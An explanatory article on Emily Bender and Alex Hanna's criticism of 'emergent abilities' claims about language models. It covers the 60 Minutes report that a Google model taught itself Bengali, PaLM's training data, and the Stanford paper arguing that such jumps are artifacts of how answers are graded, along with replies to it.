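# Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's criticism of "emergent abilities" claims about language models

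## What "emergent abilities" means and what Bender and Hanna object to

Since about 2022, many researchers have described large language models, which are programs that produce text, as having "emergent abilities", meaning skills that small models lack but that appear once a model is big enough. Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, have persistently criticized that description. Since August 2022 they have hosted *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, at first a livestream and later a podcast, in which they read inflated claims about AI aloud and humorously criticize them. They also criticize such claims at length in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call these claims "AI hype" and treat much of the talk about emergent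 abilities as an example.

### How a language model works

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose initial values are not useful. To train it, engineers feed in a very large body of text, cut into tokens (a token is a word, part of a word, or a digit). At each position, the program computes a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability of *p*, the error, or loss, is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Engineers write no rules for addition or Persian, so whatever the parameters come to encode about either comes from text that people wrote.

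A user gives the finished model a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model adds one likely token after another until it stops. Testers often use few-shot prompting, in which they write out a couple of solved problems, add an unsolved one, and check whether the continuation is correct. None of this changes the model's parameters. Before releasing a product, companies usually train the model further on written instructions paired with suitable responses and on people's ratings of its output. This later training matters for the argument about labour below.

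### The 2022 definition

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina surveyed published results. The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". As developers increase a model's scale, meaning its number of parameters, the amount of its training text or the number of computing operations (FLOPs) used to train it, its average loss falls along a smooth curve, over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks do not always improve as smoothly. On a graph of score against scale, the line for an emergent ability stays near the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above that level. The idea goes back to a 1972 essay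 by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different".

Arithmetic is the clearest example. One test consists of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs before its scores rose from near zero. Among the GPT-3 models, only the full-size version, with 175 billion parameters, could add four- and five-digit numbers.

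Wei and colleagues compared three families of models on MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects such as history, law and mathematics. Averaged over all the subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did much better.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing would get half the items right. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the cause was its left-to-right design, in which the model predicts each token only from the ones before it, and they proposed training a model of similar size that uses context on both sides. Google then trained PaLM, another left-to-right model, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and it scored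 above chance. Of the three examples, this one best supports the argument that emergence is hard to foresee, because GPT-3's developers are on record proposing a change that turned out to be unnecessary.

The model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while PaLM did better with only 62 billion. Wei and colleagues, who defined "emergent" for language models, suggest that one reason may be PaLM's better training data, which had more code and more text in other languages. Answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's dataset and the 62-billion-parameter size. Wei and colleagues therefore did consider training data, although a common complaint about the word "emergent" is that it makes people forget the data.

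### Three claims under one word

Outside that survey, people use "emergent" for at least three different claims:

- **A jump.** Scores rise suddenly, at a scale nobody predicted.
- **An untargeted skill.** The model can do something its developers never specifically trained it to do.
- **A self-taught machine.** The program acquired a skill on its own, in some way its makers cannot account for.

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities by a jump in performance between small and large models. They call the jump "unpredictable" in the narrow sense that extending the line through the small models' scores does not give the large model's score. This definition concerns forecasting and implies nothing about what goes on inside the program. They also caution that a metric such as exact string match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, can make steady improvement look abrupt. A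 Stanford group based a critique on that possibility a year later.

They also claimed, though more loosely, that models gain skills their developers did not target, writing that the tasks in their few-shot tests are "not explicitly included in pre-training". The word "explicitly" matters because the training data can contain examples of a task that the developers never planned for. Nobody made three-digit addition a training objective, for example, but a large scrape of human writing will contain sums.

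Either of these two claims can be true without the other. GPT-3 set a record on a trivia benchmark from few-shot prompts alone, with no sudden jump in performance as model size increased, and Wei and colleagues say that such a result is not necessarily emergent. They also list a case in which a skill had a threshold even though researchers deliberately trained for it. The researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of computations such as eight-digit addition, and the steps helped only in models with at least 40 million parameters.

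Nothing in the survey supports the idea that a model teaches itself. The closest it comes is saying that there are "currently few compelling explanations" for why abilities appear when they do. It offers some partial explanations. A problem that takes several steps in sequence may need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and recalling facts may need enough parameters to store them. Being unable to predict where a threshold will fall is not evidence that a machine chose what to study. Still, some of the survey's phrasing could encourage that reading, such as the question of whether more scaling could "endow" models with new abilities. The self-taught reading is the one that reached a mass audience in 2023, when *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had taught itself Bengali.

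Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni use the term "strategic polysemy" for the habit of using a word in both a narrow technical sense and a broader, more human-sounding one at the same time. The examples in their abstract, which appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), include "hallucination" and "agent". They don't include "emergent", though it fits the description.

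### The objection

Bender and Hanna approach the subject through marketing. They define hype as the aggrandizement of something that you supposedly must buy or invest in early or else miss out. AI hype, they argue, also ties the sale to a popular fantasy of sentient machines. They call "AI" itself a marketing term that lumps together loan approval, face matching, film recommendations, translation and chatbots as if one intelligence drove them all. They would rather people talked about automation and asked which task a given system automates.

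Bender and Hanna draw on linguistics to explain why the fantasy takes hold. People make sense of words by working out what somebody must have meant by them, which involves imagining a mind behind the words. They do this by reflex, even when nobody is there. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna grant that chatbots are impressive technology but call the effect a parlor trick. The classic demonstration is ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that used simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that current chatbots, though far more complex, also only manipulate linguistic form. The podcast has a fuller argument that text alone cannot teach meaning.

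Bender applied this to emergent abilities in Hendrix's *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (2023), an interview with her and Hanna. Someone had called Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru "capability deniers", and Hanna asked what "capability" meant. Bender guessed that it referred to the "supposed emergent abilities" that people take for sparks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. She said that people who see such things are fooling themselves by making sense of plausible text.

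The objection that people read a mind into fluent prose does not answer the 2022 survey, because marking three-digit sums only requires checking whether the digits are right.

Bender makes a better argument in a footnote to her 2026 article. She points out that people infer a "capability" from performance on a finite set of test questions. She considers that inference unsupported without a theory of how the system as built produces better-than-chance output. Her rival hypothesis is that the program models which word forms tend to follow which, and the testers interpret the result as, for instance, reasoning. This is a reasonable reply to someone who claims that an ability is "present" in a large model, since the tester has only a score. But even if she is right, some sizes of model still beat chance and others did not. Her objection would also apply equally to a skill that improved smoothly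 from the smallest model to the largest, so it is an objection to the word "ability" rather than to "emergent".

In the same footnote, Bender finds it "quite suspect" that promoters of language models call the source of these capabilities mysterious. The context is an old hope in cognitive science that building a mind would be a way of understanding one, and she cites critics of that hope with approval. Her suspicion is somewhat justified against people who promised insight through building, but less so against an engineer who says only that the training procedure set billions of numbers and that nobody has worked out what most of them do.

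Bender and Inie (2026) address agency in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They argue that describing an automated system in terms borrowed from human thought puts the system "in the driver's seat" and hides the people who build and use it. They repeat a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has begged the question. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. Bender and Inie advise describing what a model is good *for* rather than what it is good *at*.

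McDermott's renaming is quite a good test of the three claims. It leaves "Scores on three-digit addition left zero at 13 billion parameters" and "the developers did not train for this test in particular" unchanged. But without the implication of a mind, "It taught itself" means only that the parameters changed during training, which is true of everything a language model can do. Bender and Hanna make a related complaint about "sparks", the word Microsoft researchers used in 2023 when they credited GPT-4 with early signs of AGI. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'* (2025), they observe that the word suggests something about to catch fire and spread of its own accord, which "emergent" also suggests a little.

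If a skill seems to appear on its own, people also have no reason to ask what went into it. Bender argues that companies benefit when the public believes a product's functions come from the system's "intelligence" or from clever engineering. She cites an estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that data work makes up about 80% of the effort behind a machine-learning product. The estimate is from 2020 and covers machine learning in general, so it is weak evidence about language models. For language models specifically, she lists text scraped from the internet, pirated books, labels from very poorly paid workers, and ratings from data workers or users that are used to steer a model after its initial training.

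The 2022 survey contains a good illustration of her point. One of the emergent abilities it lists is following written instructions. The first team to study this with a left-to-right model found that training on instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more. Another team then got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI later added human feedback, and Wei and colleagues report that human raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of much larger ones. After people had rated enough outputs, an ability that had looked like a product of size was available in a model about a fiftieth as large. Bender cites the same OpenAI study as an example of the human work behind the "AI" label.

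The last part of the objection concerns responsibility. In her article, Bender quotes a criterion that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use for deciding what counts as AI: did the developers specify the behaviour in code, or did it "indirectly emerge", for example through learning from examples? This is a looser sense of emergence than any in the survey, and all language model output meets it. On her reading, the criterion picks out whatever in a system its coders cannot directly take credit for. Coders who cannot take credit for a behaviour can also more easily avoid blame for it. Bender prefers the view of the critic Ali Alkhatib, who asks what such claims of autonomy do to the people who have to deal with the systems.

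Bender's sharpest example comes from Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender thinks elected officials are shirking judgments that are theirs to make. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) likewise call talk of AGI a convenient way for technology executives to avoid accountability. An outside commentary, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), also argues that human-sounding language in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions.

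Diella has no scaling curve, though. The idea that a program learned its behaviour on its own excuses companies in a way that a jump in test scores does not, because it implies that no company chose the text the program was trained on.

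## The 60 Minutes claim that a Google model taught itself Bengali

On 16 April 2023, the CBS program *60 Minutes* aired a segment mostly about Bard, the chatbot Google had just released. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley calls "emergent properties" the most mysterious of the issues he had discussed with Google. "Some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have," he said. In his example, a Google program adapted "on its own" after somebody prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

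James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said the company had discovered that the program could "translate all of Bengali" after very little prompting in Bengali. He added that Google now had a research effort aimed at a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said people in the field call such systems a "black box". Pelley asked why Google had turned a system loose on society without fully understanding it, and Pichai replied that he didn't think we fully understand the human mind either.

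Earlier in the segment, Manyika had described the technology soberly. He said "there's nobody there" and explained that Bard predicts the next word, much as "peanut butter" usually leads to "jelly", and that it can sound human because it learned from text people wrote.

Pelley did not name the program that answered in Bengali. BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, the model underlying Bard, and a CBS spokesperson confirmed this to The Daily Beast. Google had demonstrated the same ability eleven months earlier at its developer conference, where Pichai (2022) gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in Bengali and in English, and then asked it new ones. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh. Pichai said this was not that surprising, since "you would expect that content to exist in Bengali", which implies that PaLM's training text included Bengali. He was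 more impressed that it could also list popular pizza toppings in New York, because PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and nobody had explicitly taught it to translate. On 60 Minutes, this became a claim that the program had not been trained on Bengali at all.

### The Bengali in the training data

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team, refuted Pelley's version by looking at what Google had published. As BuzzFeed News reported, she pointed out that the paper on PaLM gives Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That sounds like almost nothing, but PaLM's training text came to 780 billion tokens:

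780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000 tokens

The Daily Beast reported a similar count, roughly 194 million Bengali tokens, from the datasheet in the same paper. Fox News gave the share as .006%, or about 47 million tokens, which doesn't fit that count. Even if a Bengali word takes four tokens on average, 200 million tokens is 50 million words, or about 500 novels.

So Pelley's statement was false. Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed otherwise. That seems fair with regard to Pelley's sentence, which was narration that Manyika and Pichai may not have heard before the broadcast. But Manyika's remark that a little prompting had led to translating "all of Bengali" also made it sound as if the model had learned the language from the prompting.

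Mitchell explained the prompting differently. She wrote that a model trained on Bengali, when given Bengali, "will quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali". A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) published *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, whose results support her. The three had access to PaLM's training text, and two of them worked at Google. They had PaLM translate 1,012 Wikipedia sentences and scored its Bengali output from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how closely strings of characters match a human translation.

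PaLM scored 27.8 when it was given no worked examples and the names of both languages were written in English, and only two-thirds of its output was in Bengali. Five worked examples raised the score to 47.2. Without examples, writing the label "Bengali" in Bengali raised the score from 27.8 to 43.5, and nearly all the output was then in Bengali. A one-word label contains far too little information to teach a language, so most of the skill must already have been in the parameters.

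### Bender's objections

Bender responded in a Twitter thread, a post on Medium and comments to reporters. She began with the phrase "all of Bengali", which she called an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" in an interview with BuzzFeed News. She asked what the phrase would mean and how Google had tested it, which Manyika hadn't said. The Wikipedia test is the kind of evidence she was asking for. On BLEU, a metric that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali into English with five worked examples, against 47.2 from French. This is a respectable result on encyclopedia sentences, but the test doesn't cover regional dialects, legal documents or poetry, and Bender was right that nobody had shown the model could translate all of Bengali.

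Her second complaint was that Manyika's statement ignored or hid the Bengali text in the training data. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, in the web developer Baldur Bjarnason's notes, quotes the key line of her Medium post: "if you create ignorance about the training data", of course the system's performance will be surprising. This is her most useful point about emergence in general, because it makes surprise depend on what the observer knows. An answer in Bengali seems miraculous to viewers who believe the program has never encountered the language, but not to those who know it is continuing text after training on 200 million tokens of Bengali.

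Google's researchers had published the figure, so Mitchell only had to look it up. Finding out whether the training text also included translations was much harder, because it required searching the text itself, which outsiders could not do.

Bender also tweeted that the term "emergent properties" seems to be "the respectable way of saying ...", and that it was "still bullshit". This is a reasonable description of the broadcast, in which Pichai told Pelley that some people see the algorithms as merely repeating what was online, while others see "emergent properties, to be creative, to reason, to plan". It is a weaker criticism of Wei and colleagues' definition, which is only about test scores.

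Bender was angriest about Pichai's remark that we don't understand the human mind either. In the Medium post, as quoted in AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, she called it a "rhetorical sleight of hand". Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it doesn't understand, a question that doesn't apply to humans because companies don't release them. She wrote that the comparison invites people to picture Bard as something like a person whose behaviour we have to live with or patiently train. Pichai had also said that the debate over emergent properties called for humility. Bender answered that humility would mean not putting out "unscoped, untested systems" and expecting the world to deal with them. According to Fox News, she also told reporters to push back whenever an AI promoter says that we don't understand humans either.

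She told BuzzFeed News that when technology leaders suggest their systems have mysterious properties, they make it harder to create appropriate regulation and let companies shift accountability onto the systems. She offered no example of a regulator who had been misled, and Pichai called in the broadcast for regulations, laws against abuse and international treaties. Still, her concern is plausible, because it is hard to think of a rule that would help a legislator who believes the model's Bengali came from nowhere. A legislator who thinks it came from Google's choice of text can demand a record of that text and tests of the product.

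### Whether PaLM learned to translate on its own

Google's reply to BuzzFeed News made a narrower claim than Pelley had. Post said that PaLM had learned "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but that Google had not trained it to translate, to answer questions, or to do both at once. "It learned these emergent capabilities on its own, and that is an impressive achievement," Post said.

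Briakou and colleagues tested the part about translation. They used a program that labels the language of each token to find training passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then split those passages into sentences and used a second program to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. If an English sentence and a foreign one in the same passage had similar enough lists, they counted the two as a translation pair.

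The researchers found more than 30 million translation pairs, covering all 44 languages. French had 6.6 million and Bengali had 43,046, with the Bengali pairs spread over 16,138 passages. The researchers read 100 of the mixed English and French passages and found translations in about a fifth, such as a mathematics abstract printed in both languages. They didn't check the Bengali passages this way, and they warn that their tools may be less accurate for languages with little text online. But unless nearly all of the 43,046 Bengali pairs are mistakes, Pichai was wrong to tell his 2022 audience that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English.

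The pairs also complicate Post's distinction between completing sentences and learning to translate. If a training passage gives an abstract in English and then in French, a model can predict the French much more easily by using the English, so ordinary next-token training rewards parameters that link the two. Completing such passages is therefore practice in translation, even though nobody at Google set translation as a training task.

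To find out how much this accidental exposure to translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages containing translation pairs, which made up about 0.5% of the text. They replaced the removed passages with an equal amount of other mixed-language text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English when the prompt included five example translations. The last column is the average for 29 languages, including Bengali, that had relatively little text in the data.

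| Model size (parameters) | Training text | French, German, Spanish and Italian | 29 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | complete | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 billion | translations removed | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| 8 billion | complete | 30.4 | 6.6 |
| 8 billion | translations removed | 27.4 | 5.0 |
| 540 billion (PaLM) | complete | 40.6 | 35.4 |

At 1 billion parameters, removing the translations lowered the score for the four big European languages by 5.9 points, or 40%. With no worked examples in the prompt, it fell 7.4 points, from 12.5 to 5.1. At 8 billion parameters, it fell only 3.0 points with examples and 1.8 without. The larger model evidently learned more from text that wasn't translated. For the group that includes Bengali, removing the translations still lowered the score by about a quarter at 8 billion parameters, though that score was already very low.

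Nobody repeated the experiment at 540 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much PaLM's Bengali ability depends on those 43,046 pairs. The trend suggests that it depends on them less than a small model's would, but that trend is based on only two model sizes.

Briakou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text that was as close to English-only as their filters could make it. With no worked examples, it scored 17.3 when translating from the four European languages into English. But it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, so it failed on Bengali, which has its own script. This is about as close as anyone came to testing what Pelley described, a model with no training in Bengali.

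The last row of the table complicates Bender's point about ignorance. With a similar mix of training text, the model with 1 billion parameters could translate almost nothing from the low-resource languages, while the one with 540 billion could translate a good deal. PaLM also processed about seven times as much text as the small models, so size alone may not explain the difference. But the largest model's performance could still have surprised someone who knew exactly what was in the data, particularly since a conventional translation system learns from far more examples than Bengali had. One standard collection for French and English holds 40.8 million pairs.

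Google's claim is therefore partly right. Google gave PaLM no separate translation objective, and PaLM came to translate Bengali fairly well. But the words "on its own" are harder to defend because the training text contained tens of thousands of apparent translations. Briakou and colleagues did not search for question-and-answer text, so their study does not test the part of Post's statement about answering questions.

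In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an October 2023 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) read out an essay's assertion that models can translate between two languages even when the training data has no example translations for that pair. Hanna asked whether this was true, and Bender brought up the "terrible" *60 Minutes* segment. She said PaLM absolutely had not learned Bengali without any Bengali. But she thought it plausible that a system with translations between Bengali and Hindi, and between Hindi and English, would produce some translation between Bengali and English.

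She went further and said that one can get "interestingly far" with text in each language separately plus a seed lexicon (a short bilingual word list). This works because words with the same meaning tend to appear near words with similar meanings in any language. The Bengali word for "rain" appears near the words for "cloud" and "umbrella", much as the English word does. A few known word pairs are enough to match the patterns in the two languages, and a program can then guess the translations of words not on the list.

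Bender would not use the result anywhere that accuracy matters, but Google was more confident. In the same 2022 keynote, Pichai announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, using a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any direct translation of it. He said Google had worked with native speakers and found the quality good enough to be useful, though Google was judging its own product. Whatever the quality, Google's engineers were already producing this kind of translation on purpose a year before *60 Minutes* presented it as a mystery.

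## The Stanford paper that called emergent abilities a mirage

On 28 April 2023, twelve days after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, three Stanford computer scientists posted *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). They argued that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers grade the answers, and challenged the sudden jump in test scores that Wei and colleagues had used to define emergence. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's interview with Miranda, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

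Bender and Hanna do not appear to have cited the Stanford paper, although it supports their side of the debate. It would have suited their October 2023 episode on AGI, which came out six months later, but neither the transcript nor the reference list mentions it.

### How grading can produce a jump

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer is *L* tokens long. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that the whole answer is right is about *p*^*L*. Exact string match rewards only that outcome. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which is roughly what token edit distance counts. For a five-token answer, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same progress:

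| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, per-token accuracy rises by the same amount and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. But the exact-match score rises by 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42. On a graph, that score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model improved at a constant rate.

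To connect this with scale, Schaeffer and colleagues start from the premise, which Wei and colleagues also accept, that a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model gets bigger. They write the loss as (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. Since the loss is −log *p*, the probability *p* equals exp(−loss), and it climbs smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. When *L* is large, *p*^*L* stays near zero until *p* is close to 1, then rises steeply.

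Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

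Small test sets make partial skill even harder to detect. A model with *p* = 0.3 would score zero nearly four times out of five on a test of 100 five-token problems, and a researcher would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds numbers, for instance, a mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong too. They use the assumption as an approximation and then check whether real scores behave roughly as predicted.

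### The three tests

They began with GPT-3's arithmetic, the best-known case. They tested four versions of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. This is the most convincing result in the paper because only the grading changed.

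They also generated more test problems, which showed that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match and that scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts. But four model sizes are not many for establishing a smooth curve, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues searched it for jumps using a score that divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one size to the next. The score is high when most of the improvement comes in one step. At most five of the 39 metrics they examined showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, only four metrics did. Two of these, exact string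 match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That percentage means little without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If most do, most of the claimed jumps would appear there anyway. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models' scores jumped under multiple-choice grading, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

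"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some of the odd curves could be due to chance, since BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. The paper puts the number at about a million, but the figures it gives (220 tasks, 40 metrics, 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still a large number.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One of these networks was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder's average error fell smoothly as the network grew. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced another jump by giving a network credit only if it classified every handwritten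 character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query several of the models said to have such abilities, including PaLM, because the companies kept those models private. They also accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others are products of the metric.

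They also don't deny that size helps. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer said in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. In the same article, he went further than the paper, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022. They warned about exact match, and they measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. The Stanford group has a good answer to that, since picking the top option is itself an all-or-nothing rule. The group also made definite predictions and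 tested them by rescoring model outputs, which Wei and colleagues had not done.

### Replies from the defenders of emergence

Jason Wei, the 2022 survey's lead author, responded in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that for many tasks people want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thinks giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help much in testing whether a model can add.

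This is a fair point about usefulness. But anyone who uses it to answer the Stanford paper concedes quite a lot, by defending the importance of the jump while accepting that a softer metric removes it on some tasks. Wei's counterexamples are a stronger reply. On a task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a sharp kink. On another, several partial-credit metrics all jump at the same model size.

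He also says that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when the exact-match score will rise sharply, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in *Quanta Magazine* in February 2024. She said the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

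The Stanford group supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. All three of them co-wrote a later paper with Schoelkopf and others, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely a model's score tracked the computing power used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The figure dropped to 40% when the score was that probability as a share of the total for the listed options. Converting the shares into right-or-wrong grades weakened the correlations further.

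The wrong options make the score hard to predict. Suppose a bigger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises the probability of a tempting wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05. It now picks the wrong answer, even though it is better at producing the right one. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes.

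The Brier score doesn't help with prediction, because it depends on the same shares. On multiple-choice tests, a smooth metric turned out not to be enough for prediction, although the 2023 paper had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps vanish and had described the resulting improvement as smooth and predictable.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI looked for jumps by plotting test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores rose from the start on eight of twelve benchmarks, but on the other four, which were exams and mathematical word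 problems, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, roughly equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 11%.

They then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, as the Stanford paper would suggest, but Du and colleagues explain that this needn't mean the models were getting better at the exam. A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold. A model can approach 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses.

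This is a strong reply to the claim that a better metric always removes the threshold, but a weaker defence of suddenness, because scores climbed gradually above the threshold. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss, which doesn't require a sudden jump. The definition also shifts attention away from model size. They note that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the far larger GPT-3 on the MMLU exams with less computing power, thanks to more training text and better filtering.

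The same training recipe can give a jump or a smooth curve depending on luck, which is a more awkward finding for both camps. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed.

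As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But researchers usually train only one model at each size, because training is expensive. If one run is in the failing group and the run at the next size up is in the successful group, the graph shows a leap, though another pair of runs could show a gentle slope.

To check whether exact match was creating the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The groups remained, so the difference between the runs was real, although the size at which a single series of models jumped was partly chance. Models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them, so there was also a real minimum size. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

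They found something similar in an actual language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset part of the half-billion-parameter version and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions, repeating the process 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, while the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. A model three times the size did the same with 10%. Increasing the share of exam questions therefore had much the same effect as adding parameters, and much of the apparent jump in exam performance came from learning the exam's format.

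These are small or partly reset models, and nobody can afford hundreds of full training runs at the largest sizes. Luck may also matter less in ordinary training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites a comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, with some substantial exceptions.

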